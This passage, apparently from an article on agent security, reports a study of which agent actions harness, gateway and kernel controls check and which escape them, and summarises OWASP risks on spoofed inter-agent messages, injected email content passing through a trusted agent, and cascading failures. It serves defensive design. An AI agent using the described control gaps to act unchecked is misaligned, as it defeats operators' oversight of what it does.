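The harness and gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, used the network directly or accessed credentials. ActPlane, the kernel control, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Using all three controls would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues didn't run them together.

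The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths, and the other 11 come from the analysis. The analysis doesn't always clearly match the runs. It lists programs started by the harness as checked, but in the runs, the actions that started programs bypassed the harness's control. Toyoda and colleagues apparently count these actions as direct operations by a tool, a path the analysis lists as unchecked.

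An action is checked if a control had the opportunity to allow or block it. A checked action can still be unsafe, because a badly written policy could have allowed it.

Toyoda and colleagues classify CaMeL and FIDES as controls that run inside the agent's own process, based on documentation rather than tests. If that is right, the two systems' guarantees cover tool calls but not everything a tool does afterwards. This gap matters little for an assistant whose only tools read mail and write calendar entries, but a coding agent that runs scripts also needs restrictions in the operating system, such as a block on network access. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, Toyoda and colleagues count the second agent's actions as checked only if that agent uses the same control point or inherits the same settings. A developer who adds an agent to a protected pipeline therefore has to confirm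 that the protection covers the new agent.

### Signed messages and untrusted content

In OWASP's list of risks for agents, the entry on communication between agents is ASI07. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* summarises it as attackers faking, intercepting or altering messages because the system doesn't properly verify senders or contents. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by a security company, lists four remedies:

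- Both agents prove their identity before they exchange data over an encrypted connection.
- The sender signs each message, so the recipient can detect changes.
- The recipient rejects old messages that someone sends again.
- Agents verify the identity of other agents and services when they look for them on the network.

These measures stop an outsider from posing as the mail agent, but they don't protect against a hostile email that the real mail agent has summarised. The signature on that summary is genuine and proves only who sent it, so the trust label has to show where the content came from. The label should be in the signed part of the message, because otherwise someone who can alter messages could change "untrusted" to "trusted".

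The entry on cascading failures, ASI08, covers a single fault, whether an attack or an ordinary error, that spreads across agents, tools and workflows until it affects the whole system. According to SC Media, the symptoms OWASP describes include rapid spread, effects that cross from one customer's data to another's, and feedback loops. Developers can watch for these without knowing whether any message is true. If the email assistant normally creates two events a day and suddenly creates 50, a program can pause it and hold its outgoing messages before other agents act on them.
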